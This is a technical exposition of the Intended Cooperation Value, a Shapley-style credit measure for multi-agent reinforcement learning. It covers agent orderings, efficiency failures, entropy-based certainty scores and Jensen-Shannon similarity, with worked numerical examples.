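$$P(s' \mid s, a^1, a^2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{x} P^1(x \mid s, a^1)\,P^2(s' \mid x, a^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{x} P^2(x \mid s, a^2)\,P^1(s' \mid x, a^1).$$

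With $n$ agents, each order needs a product of $n$ factors, one per agent, although the equation in the paper stops at $n-1$. Selmonaj and colleagues concede that only simple environments may meet these conditions. Even two agents pushing a crate that neither could move alone can violate them. If the environment processes one push and then the other, the crate stays where it is both times, unless the state records the first push.

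Terry and colleagues prove that every simultaneous game has an equivalent sequential one. Their construction stores each agent's action in the state as it arrives, then resolves all the stored actions together in an extra environment step. They compare it to a card game in which the players lay their cards face down in turn and then reveal them all at once. The Sequential Value Markov Game has no environment step, so the proof does not cover it. Adding one would not help much, because the crate would move only after the last agent's sub-step, and its movement could not be attributed to any single agent's action.

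*PettingZoo* (2020), which presents a library of multi-agent environments, describes stepping through agents that could act simultaneously and queuing their actions. An environment may therefore accept actions one at a time without producing informative intermediate states.

In other environments, the order of play affects the outcome. Terry and colleagues found a bug that had gone unnoticed for years in an open-source version of Cleanup, a game in which agents clear a polluted river with beams that stop at the first dirty tile. When two agents fire from the same pair of positions, they clean either two tiles or one, depending on which agent the code numbers first. An online ICV in this game would partly reflect how the agents are numbered.

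In offline use, the observer stores the complete state at each time step, chooses an order afterwards and fills in the intermediate states with the rule for old and new components. The observer can choose any order, regardless of the environment's own, and this also works with environments that process all actions in parallel. Each order ends in the state that the game reached, but the game might not have been able to reach the intermediate states.

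### Impossible states and shared objects

Suppose three agents in a row each step one cell to the right, in a game that lets an agent enter a cell as its neighbour leaves. If the observer processes the rear agent first, that agent lands in a cell the middle agent still occupies. Only the order from front to back avoids such collisions, so five of the six orders contain a state with two agents in one cell. POSGGym's *Level Based Foraging*, a documentation page for the apple-collecting game, rules out moves into an occupied cell, so an agent trained there would never have seen two agents share one. Its policy network would still output probabilities for such a state, but nothing in training would have made them sensible. In the lock example, any order with player 3 before player 1 puts player 3 inside a lock that is still shut.

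Researchers who explain predictive models face the same problem when they combine features from different data points. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, in which a person who has never married is assigned the relationship "husband". Its method avoids this by drawing the missing features from their distribution given the known ones. The ICV has no such correction, but it has less need of one because it mixes two successive states of the same game rather than the records of two unrelated people. If agents move only a short distance between the two states, most mixtures will resemble ordinary play, though this is less likely on crowded grids.

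It is also unclear where a lock belongs in a state made up only of agents' components. If the lock is part of player 1's component, it opens in player 1's sub-step and player 1 gets the credit. If it is part of player 2's, it opens when the observer processes player 2, and player 1 gets no credit. If it is part of neither, no sub-step can open it. The definitions do not settle which choice is right. An online environment would open the lock while processing player 1's step, as the example intends, but that sub-step would then change something other than player 1's own position. Apples are even harder to place, because an apple that several agents load together vanishes as a result of all their actions.

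### Credit from the agents that follow

Given an order $\sigma$, let $\mathcal{C}^i_\sigma$ be the group of agents that come after agent $i$. A characteristic function $\nu(\mathcal{C}, s)$ assigns this group a number in a particular state, for instance how certain its members are about their next actions. If agent $i$ acts at sub-step $k$, its contribution is

$$\Delta\nu(\mathcal{C}^i_\sigma, s_{t,(k)}) = \nu(\mathcal{C}^i_\sigma, s_{t,(k)}) - \nu(\mathcal{C}^i_\sigma, s_{t,(k-1)}).$$

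The ordinary Shapley value measures a player's contribution by comparing a coalition with and without that player. The ICV instead compares the same group in two different states. This group excludes agent $i$ and any agents that have already acted.

When agent $i$ comes last, nobody follows and there is no effect to measure. Selmonaj and colleagues leave these orders out. Agent $i$ is last in $(n-1)!$ of the $n!$ orders, and the ICV gives equal weight to the rest, which form the set $\Sigma^i_+$:

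$$\Phi_i(\nu) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\;\sum_{\sigma \in \Sigma^i_+} \frac{1}{n! - (n-1)!}\; \Delta\nu(\mathcal{C}^i_\sigma, s_{t,(k)}),$$

where $T$ is the number of time steps. With three agents, 4 of the 6 orders count, each with weight 1/4. Suppose that in one joint move agent 1's action raises agent 2's score by 0.6 and agent 3's by 0.2, whoever else has already acted.

| Order | Agents that follow agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution |
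|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 and 3 | 0.8 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 and 3 | 0.8 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | None | Does not count |
| 3, 2, 1 | None | Does not count |

Agent 1's credit for this move is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.6)/4 = 0.6. A move's effect may also depend on who has already acted. If agent 3's move blocks most of what agent 1 could do for agent 2, agent 1's contribution in the order 3, 1, 2 might shrink from 0.6 to 0.2, and its credit would fall to 0.5.

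Agent 1 raised its co-players' scores by 0.8 in total but received an ICV of 0.6, because each co-player follows it in only three of the four orders that count. For a team of $n$ agents, this proportion is $n/(2(n-1))$. It is 1 for two agents, 0.75 for three and about 0.56 for ten, and it approaches one half as the team grows. The same help to the same co-players therefore gives an agent a lower ICV in a larger team, so unscaled values are not comparable between teams of different sizes.

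### Sampling and cost

The full sum soon becomes too large to compute as the number of agents grows. Selmonaj and colleagues give the computational complexity of the standard Shapley value as order $2^n$ and that of the ICV as $n$ times greater. Offline, an intermediate state depends on which agents have acted but not on their order, so ten agents have 1,024 possible combinations of old and new components at every time step. For each combination, the observer may have to query the policies of all the agents that have yet to act. Online, the same agents acting in a different order may lead to a different state, so it is no longer enough to consider each combination once.

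To reduce the work, Selmonaj and colleagues draw a single order $\sigma_t$ at each time step and use

$$\hat{\Phi}_i(\nu) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Delta\nu(\mathcal{C}^i_{\sigma_t}, s_{t,(k)}),$$

with every order in $\Sigma^i_+$ equally likely. For each agent, the observer then evaluates two states per time step. The estimate is unbiased, and the method relies on $T$ being much larger than $n$ for the differences between orders to average out.

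In the table above, a single draw gives 0.8 half the time, 0.2 a quarter of the time and 0.6 a quarter of the time. The standard deviation is about 0.24, which falls to 0.024 for an average over 100 similar moves. Credit plotted step by step is therefore much noisier than an average over an episode, and a jump in the plot may come from the draw rather than the game. Averaging over several orders at each step would reduce this noise but require more computation.

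The observer must also sample orders separately for each agent, from that agent's own set. Drawing one order from all $n!$ for the whole team and recording zero for the last agent might save time, but it would multiply every agent's expected credit by $(n-1)/n$, which is two thirds with three agents.

Online use leaves little choice of which orders to average over, because the environment processes each joint move in only one order. If it picks that order at random, repeated play samples different orders. If it always uses the same order, there is no averaging, and the last agent in that order never gets a score. Selmonaj and colleagues accept heavy computation in general because explanation methods usually run in simulation before deployment.

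### Asymmetric and causal Shapley values

Two modifications of the Shapley value for predictive models provided the pattern for the ICV. The asymmetric Shapley values of Frye and colleagues change the weights on the orders. If $v$ is the characteristic function and $w(\pi)$ is the weight of order $\pi$, with all weights adding up to 1, the share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{features up to and including } i) - v(\text{features before } i)\bigr].$$

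Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. Frye and colleagues instead suggest giving weight only to orders in which known causes come before their effects, so that a cause also gets credit for what it brings about through other features. In a model that predicts income from census data, sex had a fairly small ordinary value but the largest asymmetric one, because it shared much of its predictive power with marital status, occupation and working hours, and came before them in every order. The approach also suits data with a natural sequence. For a model that detects seizures from one second of brain activity, divided into 178 steps, asymmetric values computed in time order fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while ordinary values were spread over the whole second.

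Causal Shapley values change the characteristic function instead. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define it as the expected prediction after an intervention that sets the features in $S$ to their actual values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(\mathbf{X}) \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathbf{X}_S = \mathbf{x}_S)\right].$$

Observing a warm day makes summer more likely, but setting the temperature by hand would not change the season. Heskes and colleagues compare two days in Washington, one in October and one in December. Both were about 13 degrees, and the predicted bicycle rentals were 6,117 and 6,241. Shapley values that ignore the dependence between season and temperature attribute both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal Shapley values also give credit to the season, so they can reflect that 13 degrees is cold for the October day and warm for the December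 day.

Heskes and colleagues stress that the choice of orders and the use of interventions are independent decisions. The ICV both selects orders and fixes actions by intervention. It requires less input than the feature methods, for which the user has to supply the causal order. In *shapr* (2025), a software package that implements both feature methods, causal values also require the user to specify where hidden common causes may exist. In a game, the actions, states and time steps already provide most of that structure.

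Heskes and colleagues also separate a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect through other features. Within one joint move, the ICV includes no indirect effect through another agent's response, because all the actions are fixed. If player 1 opens a door for player 2, and player 2 then uses the next time step to clear a path for player 3, only player 2 gets credit for clearing the path.

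Without equal weights, Shapley values can be sensitive to the chosen order. Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with a model that outputs 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1. Neither feature alone helps predict the output. When the output is 1, each has an ordinary Shapley value of 1/4. Declaring that one feature precedes the other, even if the first does not influence the second, changes the asymmetric values to 0 for the earlier feature and 1/2 for the later one. An ICV with a fixed order could be just as sensitive, and it would also discard the contribution of the agent in last place.

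### Where the Shapley guarantees fail

Selmonaj and colleagues list the four Shapley axioms in an appendix but do not prove them for the ICV. Additivity holds because the formula is linear in $\nu$. An agent whose action never changes any co-player's score gets zero, as the null player axiom requires. Symmetry requires treating the agents equally, so it fails if the order of play is fixed.

The ICV does not satisfy efficiency even when all orders are equally likely. Efficiency holds for both kinds of modified Shapley value because, as Heskes and colleagues point out, each player's contribution within an order is measured from where the previous player's left off, so the contributions sum to the whole change from start to finish. Any weighting of the orders therefore preserves this total, provided that all players share the same weights. The ICV instead gives each agent its own set of orders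 and always omits the agent who moves last.

The effect is easiest to see with a shared critic, one value estimate $V$ for the whole team. For this case Selmonaj and colleagues take $\nu(\mathcal{C}, s) = V(s)$, whichever agents are still to come. Within one order, the contributions that count then add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\bigl[V(s_{t,(k)}) - V(s_{t,(k-1)})\bigr] = V(s_{t,(n-1)}) - V(s_t).$$

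This is the change in value up to the moment before the last agent moves. No agent is credited with the change from the last move, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_{t,(n-1)})$. With other scores, the contributions do not telescope, because the group of followers gets smaller at each sub-step.

If a team's value rises from 0 to 1 only when both of its two players have moved, each player has an ICV of 0 but a Shapley value of 1/2. In the order 1, 2, player 1's move leaves the value at 0. Player 2's move raises it to 1, but this contribution does not count because player 2 moves last. In the order 2, 1, the roles are swapped. The paper does not discuss this case, but the result follows from its definitions.

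More generally, take one joint move in offline use, with every order equally likely. Let $v(S)$ be the critic's estimate when exactly the agents in $S$ have moved, and let $\phi_i$ be agent $i$'s Shapley value for this $v$. Separating the orders in which $i$ is last from the others gives

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\bigl[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})\bigr] + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\Phi_i.$$

With two agents, each agent's ICV is what it would add by moving alone. The unequal partners who could earn 1 and 2 separately and 4 together have Shapley values of 1.5 and 2.5. Their ICVs are 1 and 2, which leaves out the additional 1 they gain by working together.

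With three agents, the discrepancy can be positive or negative. In each of the following tasks, the value rises by 1 in total and the agents are interchangeable, so the Shapley value gives each of them 1/3.

| What raises the team's value | Shapley value of each agent | ICV of each agent | Sum of the three ICVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must move | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Each move adds 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
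| Any two moves are enough | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.5 |

The ICV agrees with the Shapley value when the agents' contributions are independent. It is too low when every agent is necessary and too high when some agent could have stayed out. Reading it as an agent's share of the team's success is therefore misleading in the tasks where cooperation matters most.

Level-based foraging ends in such a task. In the version Selmonaj and colleagues use, all agents must surround the same apple and load it simultaneously. If an environment processed these load actions one by one, the earlier ones would change nothing that co-players could respond to, and only the last would remove the apple. No agent would earn credit for loading under any of the characteristic functions. The moves that brought the agents to the apple can still earn credit, because each new position may change the co-players' policies and the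 critic's estimate before anyone loads. In such games, an ICV therefore measures how agents prepare for a joint action, but not their part in carrying it out.

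## Scoring how certain co-players become

To compute an ICV, an observer must choose a characteristic function $\nu$, which gives the number that an agent's action is supposed to change. Without rewards or value estimates, the observer has to compute that number from the co-players' policies. One of the functions that Selmonaj and colleagues propose measures how certain the co-players are about their next actions. It builds on the information-theoretic Shapley values of Watson and colleagues, which divide up the uncertainty of a prediction instead of the prediction itself.

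### Dividing up uncertainty

Suppose that a model predicts an outcome $Y$ from several features, and that someone reveals the features' values one at a time. The payoff of a set $S$ of revealed features is the negative of the uncertainty that remains:

$$v_{IG}(S, \mathbf{x}) = -H(Y \mid \mathbf{x}_S),$$

where $\mathbf{x}_S$ stands for the values of those features in the case at hand. Feature $j$ then contributes $H(Y \mid \mathbf{x}_S) - H(Y \mid \mathbf{x}_S, x_j)$, the number of bits by which its value reduces the uncertainty. By the efficiency axiom, the credits of all the features add up to $H(Y) - H(Y \mid \mathbf{x})$, the whole drop in uncertainty from knowing no features to knowing all of them.

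This payoff requires the distribution of the outcome given every possible subset of features, which most models do not provide. Watson and colleagues therefore use a different payoff in their experiments. They hold the revealed features fixed, fill in the others from a reference distribution, compute the entropy of the model's prediction for each completed case, and average the results. The credits then add up to $H(Y \mid \mathbf{x}) - H(Y \mid \mathbf{X})$, the uncertainty in this case minus the average uncertainty over all cases. A positive credit now means a feature makes the case more uncertain than usual.

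Their example of a feature that affects only the spread has an exact solution under this second payoff. Two features, $X$ and $Z$, each take a random value between 0 and 1, and the outcome follows a normal distribution with mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$. Its entropy is $2.05 + \log_2 Z$ bits, which averages 0.60 bits over all values of $Z$. (The entropy of a continuous outcome can be negative, so only differences matter.) When $Z$ is 0.1, the entropy is 1.88 bits below average, so $Z$ gets a credit of −1.88. When $Z$ is 1, its credit is +1.44. $X$ always gets zero because the mean of a normal distribution does not affect its entropy. Under $v_{IG}$, $X$ would usually get some credit too, since learning the mean narrows the range of likely outcomes.

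The credits also separated the two roles when the models learned them from data. Watson and colleagues simulated an outcome with ten features, five of which determined its mean and the other five its variance. They trained one model to predict the mean and another to predict the variance. In each model, the credits of the five irrelevant features clustered around zero.

### The information in a single value

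A feature's credit describes one case, so it can be negative, as with the witness's report of tails in the coin example. Its average over all cases is the mutual information, which is never negative. Watson and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals 1 in 80 per cent of cases. The outcome is 1 with probability 0.75 when the feature is 1 and 0.5 when it is 0, so its entropy is 0.881 bits before the feature is known. The credit is +0.070 bits when the feature is 1 and −0.119 bits when it is 0, for a weighted average of 0.032 bits.

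Neuroscientists face the same problem when they want to know how much a neuron's response depends on one particular stimulus. Bezzi (2018), in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, compares four definitions. One is the drop in entropy that Watson and colleagues use. Another is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution for this stimulus differs from the average distribution:

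$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_r p(r) \log_2 \frac{p(r)}{q(r)}.$$

The drop in entropy and the divergence both equal the mutual information when averaged over all stimuli. Of the measures with this property, only the drop in entropy adds up correctly over successive observations, but it can be negative. The divergence doesn't add up in this way, but *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) uses it because it is the only such measure guaranteed never to be negative.

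Bezzi's example is a place cell, a neuron that fires when a rat is in one part of a track and stays silent elsewhere. Intuitively, the cell's response should be most informative about that part of the track. However, the firing rate there varies from run to run, whereas the silence elsewhere is perfectly predictable. If the rate varies enough, the drop in entropy is negative for that location, and this measure ranks it as the least informative place on the track. The other three measures rank it as the most informative. A measure based on entropy gives higher scores to predictable responses, even when an unpredictable response is more distinctive.

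### The certainty score and the lock

The certainty score, which Selmonaj and colleagues call peakedness, is the difference between the largest entropy that co-player $j$'s policy could have and its actual entropy:

$$c^j(s) = \log_2 |\mathcal{A}^j| - H(A^j \mid s).$$

It is zero if all $|\mathcal{A}^j|$ actions are equally likely and reaches $\log_2 |\mathcal{A}^j|$ if one action is certain. The characteristic function $\nu_p$ adds up the scores of the co-players that follow agent $i$ in the order of play. Since the largest possible entropy is the same before and after agent $i$'s sub-step, it cancels, and the contribution is

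$$\Delta \nu_p = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}^i_\sigma} \left[ H(A^j \mid s_{t,(k-1)}) - H(A^j \mid s_{t,(k)}) \right].$$

This has the same form as a feature's contribution under $v_{IG}$, with an agent's action in place of a feature value.

Player 2 becomes more certain in the key-and-lock example, but a small change to the example makes player 2 less certain. In the altered version, the key opens only locks that do not lead to the target, and player 2's policy becomes uniform. All probabilities are again invented.

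| | Before player 1's step | After a useful lock opens | After useless locks open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Down | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Left | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Right | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Entropy in bits | 1.571 | 0.848 | 2.000 |
| Certainty score in bits | 0.429 | 1.152 | 0.000 |
| Player 1's credit in bits | | +0.72 | −0.43 |

With two players, only the order in which player 1 goes first counts, so these are also player 1's ICVs for the single move. Franzmeyer and colleagues' immediate choice would give the opposite signs because it is the entropy itself, so an assistant trained to raise it would prefer the useless locks.

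Player 1 gets this negative credit only if locks that lead nowhere distract player 2. If player 2 had learned the game well, it would ignore those locks, and player 1 would earn about zero. The score can also penalise useful options. If player 1 opened a second path as good as the first, player 2 might divide its probability between them, and player 1 would lose credit even though it had made the task easier.

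Replacing the drop in entropy with the divergence would remove the signs, because divergence is never negative. The divergence from player 2's earlier policy is 1.50 bits for the useful lock and 0.43 bits for the useless ones. This would show that player 1 had a larger effect with the useful lock, but not that player 2 became less certain with the useless ones.

### Proposition 2 and its proof

Selmonaj and colleagues claim a closer link between certainty and influence. Their Proposition 2 equates the change in certainty with mutual information:

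$$\Delta \nu_p = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}^i_\sigma} I(A^j; a^i \mid s_{t,(k-1)}).$$

According to the paper, if agent $i$'s policy maximises each of these terms, the change equals the sum of its instrumental empowerments over the co-players. If this held, an observer could measure influence from the entropies of a few policies, without calculating any channel capacity.

The proof begins by substituting the definition of the certainty score, which gives the difference between two entropies shown above. This step is exact.

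Next, it replaces the co-player's policy in the new state with the policy the co-player would have in the old state if it knew agent $i$'s action, and assumes that the two are approximately the same. In the lock example, learning that player 1 will step on the key is assumed to have the same effect on player 2 as finding the lock open. Player 2's policy does not take player 1's action as an input, so there is no separate policy to compare. If the action always leads to the same state, the policy given the action can be defined as the policy in that new state. The assumption fails if the result is random. Suppose the key jams half the time. An open lock still gives player 1 a credit of +0.72 bits, and a jammed one gives zero. But someone who knew only that player 1 had stepped on the key would have to mix the two resulting policies. The mixture has an entropy of 1.576 bits, slightly more than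 before the step, so the action would receive no positive credit.

The last step of the proof replaces the difference between the entropies with mutual information, citing the definition. However, mutual information averages over the actions that agent $i$ might have taken, while the proof uses only the action it took. The useless locks are a counterexample, since player 1's credit is −0.43 bits and mutual information is never negative.

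Selmonaj and colleagues write the action with a lowercase $a$, much as Watson and colleagues write a single feature value. If $I(A^j; a^i \mid s)$ simply denotes the drop in entropy caused by one action, the equation holds, apart from the assumption about the new state. But this quantity can be negative, and its maximum is not a channel capacity, so empowerment no longer follows from the equation.

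### Averaging over actions

Averaging over agent $i$'s possible actions would seem to repair the proof, as it does for Watson and colleagues' feature. It does so only if the starting point is right. Mutual information compares the co-player's later policies with their mixture, weighted by how likely agent $i$ is to take each action. The certainty score compares them with the policy that the co-player had before the sub-step. If each action has a fixed result, then

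$$\sum_a \pi^i(a \mid s)\left[H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after } a}\right] = I(A^j; A^i \mid s) + \left[H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{mixture}}\right].$$

The average change in certainty therefore equals the mutual information only if the earlier policy has the same entropy as the mixture of the later policies. In the following cases, agent $i$ has two equally likely actions, and the co-player also chooses between two actions.

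| Co-player's earlier policy | After action 1 | After action 2 | Average change in certainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.266 bits | 0.147 bits |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.147 bits | 0.147 bits |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0 bits | 0.531 bits |

In the top row, action 1 reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.469, a gain of 0.531, and action 2 leaves it unchanged, so the average gain is 0.266 bits. The mixture of the two later policies is 0.7/0.3, with an entropy of 0.881 bits. On average, 0.734 bits remain once agent $i$'s action is known, so the mutual information is 0.147 bits. The average gain exceeds the mutual information by 0.119 bits, which is the difference between the earlier policy's entropy and that of the mixture. In the middle row, the earlier policy equals the mixture, so the two measures agree.

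The bottom row shows the opposite error. Action 2 reverses the co-player's preference but leaves it equally certain, so the certainty score records no effect. Watson and colleagues prove that such exact cancellations are vanishingly rare among all possible distributions, but warn that near-cancellations may be common in finite data. Exact cancellations may also be less rare in games. On a symmetrical board, for example, moving the goal from a co-player's left to its right could turn its policy into a mirror image with the same entropy.

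The co-player's earlier policy would match the mixture if it already allowed for agent $i$'s possible actions in the right proportions. Selmonaj and colleagues have player 2 keep some probability on going left in case player 1 opens the lock. But agents learn to earn reward, and matching these proportions usually earns none. If player 1 opens the lock half the time, player 2's best policy may not be to go left half the time.

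The condition about empowerment adds a further difficulty because it requires agent $i$ to choose its actions to maximise its influence on every co-player at once, although the best distribution may differ between co-players. Trained agents rarely do this, and the equation would still fail if one did. In the original lock example, player 1's instrumental empowerment is about 0.37 bits, but stepping on the key changes the certainty score by 0.72 bits and waiting changes it by zero. If player 1 always steps on the key, the mutual information is zero because its action never varies, but its credit is still 0.72 bits.

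None of this affects the calculation of the ICV, which uses only the entropies. It does mean that a certainty-based ICV measures how an action changed the co-players' uncertainty, and is neither an estimate of mutual information nor limited by empowerment. To calculate the mutual information, an observer can try each of agent $i$'s actions in a simulator, look up the co-player's policy in each resulting state and weight the policies by $\pi^i$. Stored games are not enough, because they contain only the results of the actions the agents took.

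### Temperature and training

A policy network usually produces a number called a logit for each action and converts the logits $z_a$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{z_b/\tau}}.$$

Whoever runs the agent can change the temperature $\tau$ without further training. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly across the actions, but doesn't change the network or its ranking of them. With two actions whose logits differ by 2, the better one has a probability of 0.88 at temperature 1, and the entropy is 0.53 bits. At temperature 2, its probability falls to 0.73 and the entropy rises to 0.84 bits.

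The temperature can reverse the order of two agents' credits, though it would do little harm if it only rescaled every credit by the same factor. Suppose one teammate's action widens the gap between a co-player's logits from 0 to 1, and another's widens it from 2 to 4.

| Temperature | Credit for widening the gap from 0 to 1 | Credit for widening the gap from 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 bits | 0.13 bits |
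| 1 | 0.16 bits | 0.40 bits |
| 2 | 0.04 bits | 0.31 bits |

At temperature 0.5, the co-player is already nearly certain when the gap is 2, so widening the gap adds little certainty. At higher temperatures, a gap of 1 barely moves the policy from an even split. Dividing all the credits by the largest one, as Selmonaj and colleagues do before reporting their results, would not remove the reversal.

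Training affects the entropy as well. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simple policy-gradient methods can settle too early on a nearly deterministic policy, after which the agent keeps repeating its first choices even if better ones exist. Many implementations therefore add an entropy bonus to the training objective:

$$J_{\text{total}} = J_{\text{reward}} + \beta\, H(\pi).$$

A larger coefficient $\beta$ keeps the policy more random, so the entropy measured later depends partly on $\beta$. A very certain policy may result from good learning or from learning that stopped too soon.

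Small changes in $\beta$ can have large effects. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a language model on mathematics problems. The model's entropy stayed under control when $\beta$ was 0.001 but exploded by the 40th training step when it was 0.005. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) tested a standard training method on the cooperative games Hanabi, Overcooked and Yokai. There, $\beta$ strongly affected how well agents from separate training runs played together.

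Forkel and colleagues also found that high coefficients often reduced the score of agents that had trained together. Making the policies greedy after training, so that each agent always takes its most likely action, often recovered the loss. But a greedy policy has zero entropy in every state, so no teammate can earn credit for making the agent more certain, even by opening the only path to the target. The original policy gives usable scores for credit, but the agent may no longer be running it.

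In the cooperative games that Amato describes, some deterministic joint policy is always optimal, so good play does not require this randomness. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) proves the same for its own setting by working backwards from the last time step. Once the later choices are fixed, the expected reward is a weighted average over joint actions, and no weighted average can exceed its largest term. Selmonaj and colleagues assume random policies, arguing that these are generally more robust. In cooperative games, the certainty score therefore depends on whatever randomness remains after training. In competitive games, high certainty may be a weakness because a predictable player can be exploited.

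A spread-out policy can mean that several actions are equally good or that the network has not learned which is best. Watson and colleagues separate these two kinds of uncertainty in predictive models by training several models. The average entropy of the models' predictions measures uncertainty in the data, and the extra entropy of the averaged prediction measures disagreement between the models. An observer could do the same with policies from several training runs, but teams may settle on different, equally good conventions, which would count as disagreement. A high entropy coefficient might help, since Forkel and colleagues prove that a high enough coefficient leads every run to the same joint policy in a simplified setting where a table with an entry for every situation replaces the neural network.

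### Adding up several co-players

A group's certainty score is the sum of its members' scores. This sum is exact if the co-players choose independently given the state, because the entropy of independent choices is the sum of their entropies. Selmonaj and colleagues' model meets this condition, since the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' individual probabilities. *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (2026) notes that in most multi-agent training methods, too, each agent draws its action independently from its own policy. The exceptions are policies that choose the agents' actions one after another, using each choice as an input to the next.

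Independent agents can still act in correlated ways if they observe the same thing. This causes no error when the observer knows every input to their policies. But if two co-players respond to a flag that is missing from the observer's data, the pair's actions will look more uncertain than they are.

In some tasks, agents do better if they choose jointly. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) gives the example of a rule that exactly $K$ agents must act. Suppose exactly one of two agents must act. If each acts independently with probability $p$, they succeed with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. They can do better if one always acts and the other always waits, but they must know their roles beforehand. Letting one agent's choice depend on the other's solves the problem without fixed roles.

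Suppose two co-players each act or wait with equal probability, independently of each other. Player 1 then does something that leads them to coordinate, so that one co-player still chooses at random but the other always does the opposite. Each co-player on its own is still equally likely to act or wait, so player 1's certainty credit is zero. But the uncertainty about the pair has fallen from 2 bits to 1, because one co-player's choice now determines the other's.

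The missing amount is the change in total correlation, the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy. For a group of co-players $\mathcal{C}$,

$$\sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}} H(A^j \mid s) = H(A^{\mathcal{C}} \mid s) + TC(A^{\mathcal{C}} \mid s).$$

In the example, player 1's action lowers the joint entropy by 1 bit and raises the total correlation by 1 bit, so their sum stays the same. The certainty score is too low for an action that makes co-players coordinate more closely and too high for one that makes them more independent.

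Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026) apply the same accounting to models that predict several quantities at once, such as the temperature at each hour of a day, in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*. They define Shapley values at three levels. The marginal level uses the entropy of each output separately, the sequential level uses the entropy of each output given the earlier ones, and the joint level uses the entropy of all outputs together. A feature's sequential credits always add up to its joint credit. Its marginal credits also do if the outputs are independent given the features. Otherwise, their sum differs from the joint credit by the feature's effect on total correlation.

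One test used simulated forecasts with four outputs and four features, one of which controlled only the correlation between the outputs. That feature received zero credit at the marginal level but reduced uncertainty more than any other feature at the sequential level. In a model of bicycle rentals, the early-morning temperature on one weekend day lowered the uncertainty of the whole forecast while greatly increasing the dependence between times of day.

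The certainty score corresponds to the marginal level, with co-players in place of outputs. Koenen and colleagues did not study agents, so their results don't show how much credit the score misses in actual games. For policies that pick actions one after another, an observer could estimate the joint entropy with the method they suggest for step-by-step forecasting models. The observer would sample the earlier agents' actions, compute the entropy of the next agent's policy given each sample, average over the samples, and add up the averages across agents. This avoids listing every joint action. The order in which the observer takes the agents changes the amount assigned to each agent but not the joint total, and a team has no natural order like the hours of a day.

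## Scoring agreement between agents, and the value-based check

The certainty score ignores which action a co-player prefers, so player 1 gets no credit for a move that switches player 2 from being certain to go left to being certain to go right. Selmonaj and colleagues therefore add a characteristic function that compares policies action by action. They also want to know whether agents act as their co-players would expect, which requires comparing at least two policies.

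### The Jensen-Shannon divergence

Their comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, one of a class of measures that Lin (1991), in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, introduced. It mixes two distributions $p$ and $q$ equally and averages their Kullback-Leibler divergences from the mixture:

$$JSD(p \,\|\, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(p \,\|\, u) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(q \,\|\, u), \qquad u = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q).$$

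For two policies with probabilities 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9, the mixture is an even split. Each policy diverges from it by $0.9 \log_2 1.8 + 0.1 \log_2 0.2 = 0.531$ bits, so the average, which is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is also 0.531 bits. Infomeasure's documentation page *Jensen–Shannon Divergence (JSD)* gives an equivalent form, the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the two distributions, which here is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531.

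The second form of the divergence is a mutual information. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two agents acts, and an observer sees only the action. The divergence is the average number of bits the observer learns about which agent acted. It ranges from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no action in common. Selmonaj and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get a similarity score.

| One policy | Other policy | Divergence | Similarity |
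|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.689 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies in the bottom row would be infinite, because each gives zero probability to the other's only action. Even when finite, it can be unstable. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how swap events changed agents' behaviour, and found that Kullback-Leibler estimates generally varied more because they are highly sensitive to low-probability outcomes.

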